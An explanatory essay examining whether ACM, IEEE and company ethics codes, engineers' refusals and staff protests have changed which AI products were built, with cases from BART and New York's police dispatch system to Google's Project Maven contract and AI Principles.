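# Have Engineers' Ethics Codes Ever Changed Which AI Products Were Built?

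## What the codes say and what would count as changing a product

A professional code is an ethics code that a professional society writes for its members. Doctors, lawyers and civil engineers have had such codes for more than a century. In computing, the two best known come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists and programmers, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose members work on everything from power grids to software. Both codes are intended for many of the people who build artificial intelligence. AI companies have also published their own codes, and their employees have at times refused work, signed petitions or gone to the press over products they thought wrong. It is hard to establish how often any of this changed what a company built or sold, because companies drop products for many reasons and rarely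 publish their deliberations.

### Three codes for people who write software

The ACM Council adopted the current ACM Code on 22 June 2018, replacing the 1992 version. Only a handful of its 25 principles bear on whether to build or release something. Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", obliges computing professionals to report any sign of a risk that might lead to harm (ACM, 2018). If leaders do nothing, the professional may have to "blow the whistle", though ACM adds that careless reporting can also do damage. The principle allows systems that are designed to cause harm, such as weapons, if the people responsible make sure that the harm is ethically justified.

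In Principle 2.5, ACM calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should either reassess them frequently or not deploy it. Read strictly, that covers every large language model on the market, so whether those products comply depends largely on what counts as frequent reassessment. Principle 2.9, which is mainly about security, also advises that where misuse or harm is predictable, the best option may be not to implement the system. Under Principle 2.6, a professional's own ethical judgment should be "the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment", which is close to a right to refuse, though the employer has not agreed to it.

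The IEEE Code is much shorter, with ten commitments on a single page. The current text dates from June 2020, according to the revision note in the copy Idaho State University gives its students. IEEE members agree to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment. They also promise not to retaliate against people who report a violation. The code mentions AI once, as "intelligent systems", in a commitment to help the public understand new technology. It has no clause about declining an assignment or holding back a product.

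The oldest of the three codes, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, gives the most support to an engineer who wants to stop a product. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, a branch of IEEE, approved it jointly, and version 5.2 carries a 1999 copyright. Engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe (clause 1.03), and they must disclose dangers to "appropriate persons or authorities" (1.04). Managers must not ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code (5.11) or punish anyone for raising ethical concerns about a project (5.12). On paper, these clauses give engineers a veto with job protection, but it works only where an employer has chosen to give the engineer's approval some force.

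All three texts predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some related professions have revised their codes since then. ICE (2026), the British civil engineers' institution, overhauled its code in April 2026 and gave the rise of AI as one reason.

A deeper difficulty is that developers may not be the ones who decide what gets built. In *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) distinguish four levels of decision, using the example of a robot that looks after elderly people. Society decides whether such robots are acceptable at all. Management decides whether to build one and how to make money from it, and a project team decides what it should be able to do. Only then do developers get the task, and they decide how to implement it, including whether the robot needs to store its video of patients. Developers who suspect that someone higher up has missed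 a serious ethical issue have a duty to check, but on this account the decision to build is not theirs. Gogoll and colleagues also argue that the codes are too abstract to guide even the choices developers do make, and that developers can pick the clause that suits them or find one afterwards to justify what they did.

They admit that the scheme is a stark simplification. It probably fits an AI lab less well than a maker of care robots, since researchers in a lab often propose the products themselves. Still, it shows that the ACM advice about not deploying or implementing a system concerns a decision that most ACM members never get to make.

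### What a society can do to a member

Under the ACM enforcement procedure in force in August 2022, a complaint normally had to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics decided whether to pursue it. A member who contested the result could have a hearing before the ACM Council, where any penalty needed the votes of three-fourths of all Council members, or before a panel of three if the member agreed. The possible penalties were a letter of admonishment, counselling, community service, bans from conferences, volunteering or publishing with ACM, suspension and expulsion. A publishing ban would hurt an academic, but an engineer on a product team could receive all of these penalties and keep their job.

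ACM's chair and chief executive may also decline any complaint. Examples include disputes in which another organisation has "a more substantial interest" and matters already before a court or a government investigator. Many disputes over a company's AI product would fall into one of these categories. The proceedings are confidential, although ACM may announce the result to its members, and Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, has reported calls for ACM to disclose more of its findings. People may therefore have complained without any case becoming public.

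IEEE allows more time, five years from the act or its discovery, and anyone may file a complaint. Under its bylaws (IEEE, 2022), a hearing board must find cause by a two-thirds vote, and the Board of Directors must then confirm the finding by two-thirds. The directors can censure, suspend or expel a member, or revoke a senior grade. They may reduce the penalty the hearing board recommends but not increase it. One sanction that IEEE made public, in IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023), was a five-year suspension under the harassment clause and did not involve a product.

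The same bylaws also allow IEEE to support engineers whose livelihood is at risk because they followed its code. It can publish findings in their favour or file a brief in a court case on the ethical principle at stake. The directors decide whether to do so, and the bylaws don't guarantee money or a new job. The provision is still relevant to an engineer considering a refusal, because the other provisions concern punishing members.

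### Where the law requires a licence

In medicine and civil engineering, the law reserves some work for licensed professionals. A doctor who loses a medical licence cannot lawfully practise, and a pharmacist cannot dispense a prescription drug without an authorised prescriber's order. In the United States, only a licensed engineer may sign, seal and submit engineering plans to a public authority for approval, according to *Why Get Licensed* from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). An engineer who seals plans is personally accountable to a state licensing board. NSPE's *What is the PE Sign/Stamp Process?* adds that on matters of public safety, the engineer's authority over the sealed work overrides even the company's.

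Licensed engineers say that the risk of losing their license affects how they behave. One told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) that they didn't want to do anything that "would jeopardize my license". ASCE was interviewing people who are enthusiastic about licensing, so the remark is weak evidence about engineers in general. It is still clear why a license could affect behavior, since a civil engineer who signs off on a dangerous design can lose their livelihood, a heavier penalty than the loss of membership an ACM member could face for doing the equivalent.

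No law requires programmers to join ACM or IEEE, and most AI engineers don't need an engineering licence. US states set their own licensing rules, and many exempt people who work on their employer's products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, where Section 6747 of the Business and Professions Code exempts employees of manufacturing, research and development, and other industrial corporations when they work on the corporation's own products, systems or services. Contractors and temporary staff count as employees. The exemption does not cover civil engineering, such as bridge design.

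NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, first offered a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013. NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas licensing board developed it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Only 81 candidates had taken the exam in five sittings when NCEES announced in 2018 that it would drop it after April 2019. Few programmers had a reason to take it because they had no legal need for the licence. The council's president, Elizabeth Beckett, returned to the subject in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) and argued that the boards should look for public risk in emerging fields outside the licensing system, without licensing everything.

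Engineers disagree about the exemption. NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* argues against it, saying that someone in the chain of decision should have a duty to safety that overrides every other consideration. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, supported the exemption for companies with proper insurance and internal safeguards, arguing that such companies already have a stake in the safety of their products. That argument assumes that companies pay for the harm they cause, and courts are still working out who pays when AI products cause harm. NSPE wants people who build AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the standards of an engineering licence. NSPE's *AI Advances* went further and proposed that a licensed or certified person should have authority to approve or reject an AI project's methods. NSPE represents people who already hold licences, so it has an interest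 in whether licences are required.

Even a licence would solve only part of the problem. A structural engineer who seals the plans for a prison vouches for the structure, but takes no position on whether the prison should be built. If the engineer refuses to seal an unsafe design, however, any replacement must also hold a licence and answer to a board for the same defect, whereas a programmer who refuses can be replaced by anyone able to program.

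### Other ways for ethics to reach a product

A company code is a company's own published principles or internal rules on what AI it will build or sell, such as Google's 2018 AI Principles. The people who write the code also control the products, so it can constrain them in a way that ACM's code cannot, but they can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Some companies appoint a committee to judge products or contracts against the code.

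Employees can also act without any code. In a refusal, an engineer declines assigned work or resigns rather than do it. The company loses one person's labour, so the refusal's force depends on how hard that person is to replace. In a staff protest, employees act jointly through a petition, an open letter or a group resignation, and the threat to the company grows with their numbers and the publicity. In whistleblowing, an insider discloses a danger or wrong to a regulator, a legislature or the press. An engineer who sends a worried memo to a manager has done what ACM asks but has not blown the whistle. Whistleblowers succeed by bringing in outsiders who have power over the company, so when a product then changes, the regulator may deserve as much credit as the engineer.

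These routes overlap in real disputes. A refusal becomes a petition, someone leaks the petition, and management writes a company code to calm the dispute. Distinguishing them is still useful because a successful petition by four thousand people is poor evidence that one engineer citing the ACM Code could have achieved the same result.

### Four tests for a claimed change

Researchers can test by experiment whether reading a code changes an engineer's answer to a hypothetical dilemma. To find out whether a real product changed, they have to search the record, first for a link between the decision and an ethical objection. Minutes, internal emails or sworn testimony from the time are the best evidence. A public statement by the company is weaker, since executives tend to credit their principles for decisions they made for other reasons, and sometimes don't want to admit that a protest influenced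 them. Timing alone is weaker still. To show that a code made the difference, researchers also have to link the objection to the code, because many people object without consulting a professional society.

A company may drop a product for reasons other than ethics, such as a law against it, bad publicity, high costs or the product not working. These reasons can mix with ethical ones. Staff protests often succeed by creating bad publicity, and in those cases the protest still deserves some credit. If the product had already failed its trials, the protest deserves very little.

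How long the change lasted matters too. Companies announce pauses, and pauses end, sometimes under a new chief executive or a new product name.

The last test is for substitution, where another company or person builds what the first one declined to build. A firm's own records can settle whether that firm built a product, but the claim that nobody built it covers everyone who could have, and far fewer cases support it. The objectors may still achieve something when there is a substitute, since it may arrive late or cost more, or the customer may have to accept stricter terms. But people who object to a product because of what it does to the public usually want it gone, and a change of supplier doesn't achieve that.

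The tests would miss a product that managers never proposed because they knew their engineers would revolt, since there would be no dispute or written record. The known cases may therefore understate the effect of engineers' ethics. They may also overstate it, because successful protests make better news stories than ones that management ignores.

Larkfield, an invented company, plans to sell insurers software that judges from callers' voices whether they are lying. In March an engineer declines to work on it and cites ACM Principle 1.2 in a memo. Forty colleagues sign a letter in support. In May the chief executive cancels the product, citing the letter in an email as the main reason and mentioning in passing that the software flagged a third of the honest callers in a trial as liars. Six months later a competitor sells the same insurers a similar system. Fourteen months after the cancellation,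 Larkfield brings the product back as "stress detection".

The email ties the cancellation to the staff protest, which is good evidence that an ethical objection played a part. The evidence that the ACM Code did is weak, because one engineer cited it and nothing suggests that the forty others or the chief executive had it in mind. The failed trial is a serious rival explanation. It would help to know whether Larkfield had kept going after earlier trials that went just as badly. If it had, the staff's letter probably tipped the decision, which kept Larkfield out of the business for fourteen months and left the insurers without the software for six months.

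## The ACM and IEEE codes: experiments and the record

In the Larkfield example, it was hard to tell whether the ACM Code had influenced anyone besides the engineer who cited it. An experiment can isolate that influence by showing the code to some engineers and withholding it from others. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports such an experiment with 63 undergraduates from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States. Nobody appears to have replicated it.

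### Eleven dilemmas, with and without the code

Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the ACM Code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas at work, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven of the dilemmas came from questions that programmers had posted on a Stack Exchange forum, and four from an older study of company codes. The researchers favoured dilemmas on which pilot participants had disagreed, since people don't need a code to make an easy choice.

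They found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, either for students or for professionals. They also tracked whether the students opened the code or spent at least thirty seconds on the page about the company, and excluding the two who did neither did not change the result.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the groups were small. On the vignette about collecting user data, 15 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose option A (31%), against 22 of the 56 who did not (39%). The gap is nearly 9 percentage points, but the standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance depending on who was assigned to each group, is also about 9 points. The data are therefore compatible with the code reducing the share of professionals who choose A by 27 points, or increasing it by nearly 10.

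Researchers usually call a difference significant once it is about twice its standard error, which would be 19 points here. Chance can shrink a real effect as easily as inflate it, so the true effect would have to be roughly 25 points for a study of this size to detect it about three times in four. If the code changed the answer of one professional in ten, the study would miss the effect more than four times in five, and detecting it reliably would take about 350 people in each group. The student groups were smaller than the professional ones, so an effect among students would be even harder to detect. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results.

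One vignette, a dilemma about intellectual property, came fairly close to a significant result. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 35 chose option A, against 28 of 56 in the control group, a gap of 21 points. A simple test of this difference alone gives a p-value of about .025, below the usual threshold of .05. However, 11 such tests will produce at least one false alarm about 43% of the time, and the researchers rightly corrected for this. The experiment makes a large effect across all the dilemmas unlikely, but it can't exclude a modest effect or one limited to some dilemmas.

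The experiment measured only what the ACM Code adds to a general appeal, because the control group had also been told that the company cared about ethics. It also recorded only what participants said they would do, when they had no deadline and no manager to disappoint. Under real pressure, engineers might forget the code, or they might find it more useful than they did in a questionnaire because they could cite it when refusing.

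One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker's software detected official tests and cut pollution only while they ran. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write test-evading software, including 43% of those who had seen the code and 38% of those who hadn't. The researchers later asked the students whether they had recognised any news stories, and 19 mentioned the scandal. None of those 19 would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would (p = .013).

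McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories of real disasters may influence developers more than a code does. This is plausible, but the students weren't assigned to learn about the Volkswagen scandal. Those who knew about it may have been more cautious anyway because they follow the news, or may have taken an ethics course that covered it. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the professionals' responses can't confirm or refute the idea.

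### Having a code and enforcing one

Research on other occupations is more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. They had borrowed their method from one of those two, a study of business students. In computing, they cite Susan Harrington, who found that codes did little to stop employees from misusing their employers' systems, and that employees' tendency to deny responsibility for the consequences mattered more.

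*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled three decades of research on unethical decisions at work. After accounting for other features of the workplace, it found that merely having a code made no detectable difference to people's choices. Employees who saw that their company enforced its code made fewer unethical choices. Several factors were also better predictors of what people did than of what they said they would do, so studies of intentions, like the ACM experiment, may understate some influences.

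The enforcement result rests on a limited number of studies, according to *Good apples in good barrels*, a later study of how personality affects responses to enforcement. A company that punishes violations probably also hires and promotes differently from one that doesn't, and these effects are hard to separate. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company takes its code seriously. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi (2018), in *Regulating for ethical culture*, argue that regulators who want to strengthen a company's ethical culture need to measure it.

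If the result holds, it is bad news for the ACM and IEEE codes, because the societies have little power to enforce them and most employers have no duty to. An employer could adopt the ACM Code and discipline people under it, but the authority would then come from the employer.

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, made a broader version of this argument in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). AI guidelines borrow heavily from medical ethics, but he identifies four things that help principles work in medicine and are missing from AI development. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient first. Their profession's long history has established what good conduct involves. They have tested methods for applying principles to cases, and they face legal and professional penalties if they fail. AI developers mostly answer to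 a company, whose interests may conflict with those of the people its product affects.

Mittelstadt explains persuasively why a list of principles is not enough, but he doesn't show that principles are useless, and legislation could supply some of the missing accountability. Others worry more about the lack of practical guidance. According to *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners' ethical concerns, vague codes leave organisations open to "ethics-washing", in which ethical language deflects criticism without any real change. Gogoll and colleagues would rather have development teams deliberate about ethical questions as part of their ordinary work, but they note that few software engineers have much training in ethics.

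### What engineers do with a concern

An engineer who recognises a problem still has to get something done about it. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The respondents could say what was wrong without being given a code or list of principles, and most of their difficulties came afterwards.

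How far these engineers got depended a lot on how much of the business their concern threatened. One engineer reported a possible fault in safety simulations for lifting cranes. There had been several well-known crane accidents, so the company investigated and found a data entry error. The same engineer also objected to a rounding rule that would have wrongly denied some people insurance, and proposed marking borderline properties for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising a concern, because it would have amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

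Refusals had mixed results. An engineer working on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told a manager to write him up or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Someone else turned down a contract, saw the company hire a replacement, and wondered whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly. Two interviewees thought their resignations had ended a project. One had heard that the client cancelled it. The other inferred this because no one left on the team was much good at software development.

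One interviewee did quote a code, the organisation's own, while trying to stop a job-matching service that didn't vet employers properly. The same person said a director had warned, after an ethics concern, that their career in the aid sector was more or less over. Money and immigration status also affected who could risk objecting. An engineer whose visa depends on employment may have to find another job quickly or leave the country.

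The respondents volunteered, so the study can't show how common any of this is, and only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a very large technology company at the time. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) surveyed 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley, 60% of them at large technology firms. It asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. Of the developers, 74% said they would build it and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the matter. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

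The sample was not fully representative, and answering a survey is easier than defying a manager, so 26% may be too high. But a company that lost a quarter of a specialised team over one feature would have a real problem. Whether those workers would leave probably depends on whether they know about each other. Miklian and Hoelscher call enforcement of codes such as ACM's weak, but they think an industry-wide code could protect workers if it resembled those of medicine or law.

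Some engineers may never consider whether to object. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene on ethical grounds but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. Research by Widder and Dawn Nafus, cited in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches, offers one explanation. AI products pass through many hands, and engineers who build one component tend to see the harm as happening several steps later. This looks much like the denial of responsibility that Harrington found mattered more than codes.

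### The BART engineers

IEEE has publicly backed engineers who lost their jobs over safety. The best-known example concerns Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the San Francisco commuter railway, which opened in 1972 with automatic train control. *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, by Stephen Unger, gives the fullest account of what IEEE did. Unger, a computer scientist at Columbia University, campaigned inside IEEE for engineers in this position, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

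Three BART engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, thought contractors were doing poor work on the train control and communications equipment. Their managers ignored them or told them not to make trouble. In November 1971 they took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Helix raised the matter with the board, which sided with management by a large majority. Management worked out who had talked to him. According to Friedlander's *Case Three Engineers vs BART*, it fired all three on 2 March 1972.

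Bruder had asked the California Society of Professional Engineers for help before the board meeting. Two members of a local chapter investigated the complaints and largely confirmed them, and after the firings the society sent a critical report to the state senate. Some of the society's officers then accused the chapter of unethical conduct, citing a provision in the society's ethics code against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter, but the episode shows that people can use a professional code to discourage a warning as well as to support one.

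On 2 October 1972, three weeks after the first passengers boarded, a short circuit in a transistor corrupted a speed command, and a train accelerated when it should have slowed. It crashed at Fremont station, injuring a few people. A panel of engineers appointed by the state senate later confirmed that parts of the system, including the train control, were below standard.

IEEE did not act until January 1975, when it filed a brief in the engineers' lawsuit against BART. It argued that an employer who fires an engineer for trying in good faith to protect public safety, as the profession's ethics require, breaches an implied term of the employment contract. The engineers had sued for $885,000 and soon settled for a reported $75,000, so the court never ruled on the argument. Unger says lawyers have used it in later cases.

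The warning did not get the train control fixed before the railway opened. *Reliability Improvement of BART Train Control* (Turner, 1978), from Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, describes work to improve it that was still going on in 1978. The engineers deserve some credit for the state senate's early scrutiny, but the crash is a more obvious reason for any later repairs. IEEE's brief can't have contributed much to those repairs, since it concerned the engineers' dismissal and came more than two years after the crash.

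### Virginia Edgerton and the police dispatch computer

The second case directly involved a computer system and ended better for the public. In 1977 Virginia Edgerton was working for a committee of New York City officials on PROMIS, a system that would give prosecutors information about their cases. She learned that the city intended to run it on the same computer as SPRINT, the system that police dispatchers used to find the nearest patrol car. She worried that the extra load would slow SPRINT down and asked for a study. Her supervisor told her to drop the matter.

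Edgerton then asked IEEE for advice. When her supervisor rejected a memo calling for a study, she sent a copy to the committee's members, and the project director dismissed her for going over his head. IEEE had no procedure for such cases. In 1978 it created a member conduct committee, which reviewed an investigation led by Unger and agreed with his group that the IEEE Code fully justified her actions. The following year she received an IEEE award for service in the public interest. The award came with a certificate and $750 (Lindsey, 1979, *CSIT honors Virginia Edgerton*).

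The city never put PROMIS on the SPRINT computer. Unger, in *Virginia Edgerton*, thinks Edgerton may have averted serious harm but admits that nobody can establish exactly why the city decided this. Her memo is a plausible reason, since it told the people in charge about the risk. The supervisor maintained that the question was already under discussion with the police department's computer staff. If so, the city might have changed its plans without the memo, but Unger found no sign that anyone qualified was studying the question.

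The role of the IEEE Code is harder to judge. Edgerton consulted IEEE before she sent the memo to the committee, so its ethics may have influenced her, or at least given her confidence. But she had already raised the problem with her supervisor, and IEEE's formal finding came after she had lost her job. This is still the stronger of the two cases for a professional code, because the city abandoned a specific plan after an engineer acted in a way that the code supports.

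IEEE has since become more cautious about supporting engineers. In *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, published on the engineering history site ETHW, the retired engineer Walter Elden recalls helping to draft the 1978 procedure and later answering calls to an IEEE ethics hotline. IEEE closed the hotline in 1998. Elden blames members in senior business positions, including a former IEEE president who told the conduct committee that IEEE should not come between engineers and their employers on ethical matters. Elden has a personal stake in the subject, since he believes he lost a job over his own professional activities. He also says the BART brief is the only one IEEE has ever filed in such a case.

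Neither system was AI. McNamara, Widder, Miklian and their colleagues do not describe any AI product that a company changed because of the ACM or IEEE code, and whether one exists is an open question. An engineer may well have quoted the ACM code in an email that never became public, and complaints to the society are confidential. In 2020 ACM's US policy committee called for a halt to many uses of face recognition, but that was lobbying by the society and did not require any engineer to invoke the code. According to *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025), it is unclear how far software professionals have adopted the two codes.

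### Could the codes work indirectly?

A defender of the codes could argue that they influence products indirectly. Universities teach the codes, graduates absorb the ideas, and companies later write similar ideas into their own rules. By the time a product changes, nobody remembers where the idea came from. The experiment can't rule this out, because people in the control group may have learned the principles years earlier.

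If the codes work mainly through teaching, engineers would probably have heard of them. In the experiment, only 39 of the 105 professionals and 24 of the 63 students knew beforehand that ACM had a code. People can absorb an idea without knowing its source, and 100 of the professionals did say that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, but most people would say that with or without a code. A better test would compare graduates whose courses covered the code with similar graduates whose courses didn't, and follow both groups into their jobs.

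What ethics courses teach also matters. Widder and colleagues cite a review of university courses on technology ethics, which found that they mainly aimed to teach students to recognise ethical issues. Fewer than a quarter covered the business pressures that determine whether anyone fixes those issues. The BART case became a standard example in engineering ethics courses, and if the Volkswagen result is right, such stories may be more useful than the principles they illustrate.

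Widder's interviews give reasons to doubt that a shared ethical vocabulary would also help engineers persuade their managers. One researcher was uneasy about a project to identify people from their faces and wanted to limit it to checking whether two pictures showed the same person. He succeeded by telling management that the team was too small for the harder task. Another interviewee said that wins for ethics were really about marketing. Engineers who use business arguments may still have learned from a code what to object to, but the code isn't what convinces their managers.

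Company rules are probably the most promising of these routes, because an employer can enforce them. One respondent to Widder's survey worked at a company where nobody had to take part in software projects for military use. Such a rule gives engineers a right to refuse, which the ACM Code can only recommend. Crediting ACM or IEEE for the rule would require drafts or minutes showing that the company had consulted their codes. Similar wording would not be enough, since fairness, transparency and accountability appear in dozens of AI guidelines.

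Developers now put instructions for AI coding agents in files stored with their projects, often named AGENTS.md, and some of these instructions concern ethics. For *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (2026), Treude, Baltes and Cheong inspected 25 projects with such files and published excerpts from six. None of the excerpts mentions ACM or IEEE. One tells the agent to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", which is at least as vague as anything in the professional codes. Another lists names from different ethnic backgrounds and tells the agent to check whether people with the same qualifications get different outcomes.

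The six examples can't show how common the practice is, and Treude and colleagues did not test whether agents follow the instructions. They propose comparing what agents do with and without the files, which is essentially the experiment McNamara and colleagues ran on people. It should be much easier to run with agents, since a researcher can repeat the same task hundreds of times and look at the code the agents write instead of asking what they would do.

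## Google and Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with machine learning, is the best-known case in which employees changed an AI contract. Google began working on it in September 2017, thousands of its employees objected, and in June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract. No professional code played a visible part. In their petition, the employees appealed to Google's own values, and ACM adopted its current code three weeks after Google's announcement.

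### What Google was building

By 2017 US drones were recording far more video than human analysts could watch, so the Pentagon set up Project Maven that April to automate some of the work. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the March 2018 article by Conger and Cameron that made Google's role public, reported that Maven's first goal was software that could detect objects in as many as 38 categories. Engineers train such software on images in which people have marked vehicles and other objects. The software then flags similar objects in new footage, and an analyst decides what to do about them. Google supplied tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, and told Conger and Cameron that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only".

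That was a fair description of what the software did at the time. It tagged objects and did not select targets or order strikes, according to sources who spoke to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom. But it was misleading about the programme's purpose. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, and his backers had always intended to use AI to target people and objects, as some employees had suspected.

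*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that special operations troops in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had begun to help them. But the Pentagon wanted to continue, so poor results don't explain why Google left, though they are a serious rival explanation in the Larkfield example.

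Google had won the contract through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, which helped keep Google's name hidden. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff the deal was worth only $9 million, but leaks soon contradicted this. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) put the expected revenue at $15 million, possibly growing to $250 million, while The Intercept reported that Google expected $250 million a year. Greene later admitted in an internal email that the $9 million figure was wrong. Even the highest estimate was about 0.2% of the 2017 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but executives also saw Maven as a route to larger defence contracts.

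### The petition and the decision

Most employees outside the cloud division learned of the contract in February 2018, five months after Google signed it, when questions about it spread on internal message boards and a mailing list. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel the project and rule out all warfare technology.

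About 4,000 employees signed the letter and about a dozen resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). Bloomberg calculated that the signatories were roughly 5% of full-time staff. Tarnoff (2018), who interviewed one of the organisers for *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon*, gives higher figures of nearly 5,000 signatures and "dozens" of resignations. The Intercept counted nearly a dozen resignations, so the lower figure for resignations is probably closer. More than 1,000 academics signed a letter of their own.

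Management gave way in stages. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) reports that Greene told a staff meeting in April that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. Employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but on 1 June Greene told cloud staff that Google would let it expire in March 2019 instead. A week later Google published a statement by Greene that the cloud business "honors its contracts", and its engineers worked on Maven for another nine months.

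There is good evidence that the protest caused the decision. Greene publicly mentioned calls to cancel the contract but did not credit them with the decision. Gizmodo, which broke the news, reported that she had told colleagues at the June meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company. This account is second-hand, but a remark to colleagues is harder to dismiss as public relations. The other usual explanations are weak, because no law prevented Google from continuing, the customer was willing to continue, and Google had expected the work to grow.

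An earlier policy on military contracts may have made Google's decision easier. When Google bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2013, it promised to honour the firm's existing military contracts but not to pursue new ones, which is almost exactly what it did with Maven. The protest may therefore have returned Google to an old policy. But the company had abandoned that policy in 2017, and nothing suggests it would have restored it without the employees' protest.

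### The Group of Nine

Earlier in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build a security feature known as an "air gap". Colleagues called them the Group of Nine. The main account is a Bloomberg report that cites four current and former employees.

Cloud companies usually keep many customers' data on shared machines. An air gap physically separates one customer's computers from the others on the network, and national security agencies like this because they know exactly which machines hold their data. Amazon and Microsoft had already built separate government clouds and held the US government's "High" security authorisation, while Google had only reached "Moderate". Without an air gap and similar measures, Google could struggle to win parts of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract that could be worth $10 billion or more.

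The engineers told their superiors that Google should not use its technology to help the government wage war. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and said the company would postpone the feature, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Another said the group had reduced the feature's scope. Bloomberg could not establish whether Google had dropped the feature or still meant to build it.

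Difficulty replacing the nine engineers could explain a delay, but hardly a decision by senior management to postpone the air gap. When only a few people understand a system, their refusal stops work on it for months while the company hires or trains others. One engineer in Widder's interviews believed that a project had ended this way. But the air gap was not very difficult technically, and Bloomberg thought Google could easily have found other engineers to build it. Replacements might still have needed time to learn Google's systems, and time was important with a large contract coming up.

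The nine were more unusual in their influence. Bloomberg's sources described them as influential engineers, celebrated by like-minded colleagues, and said their refusal helped set off the larger protests. A manager can quietly give one reluctant engineer's task to someone else, but overruling nine respected engineers who had refused together would probably have started an argument about military work across the whole division. Hölzle had also faced engineers' objections in 2013, when several threatened to resign over Google's alleged part in the government surveillance that Edward Snowden had disclosed, and he had taken their side.

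The delay was temporary, and within about four years Google had the capability that the nine engineers had objected to. In October 2021 it announced a version of its cloud that runs without any connection to Google or the internet, which it now sells to military and intelligence customers as "air-gapped". It is unclear whether the product draws on the work that the nine refused to do.

### Google's AI Principles

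The principles that Greene had promised appeared on 7 June 2018. Google set seven objectives for its AI, including that it should be socially beneficial, safe and accountable to people. It then listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks)
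- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury
- technologies for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- anything meant for a purpose that conflicts with generally recognised human rights or international law.

Google also said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. This was a compromise, since the petition had asked Google to promise never to build warfare technology.

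These rules might not have prohibited Maven. Software that labels trucks in a video does not injure anyone, and Google had called its use non-offensive. But if officers use the labels to decide which truck to bomb, the software arguably does directly facilitate injury. Greene said that Google would complete the contract in a way consistent with the principles, which suggests that executives thought the principles allowed at least some of the work.

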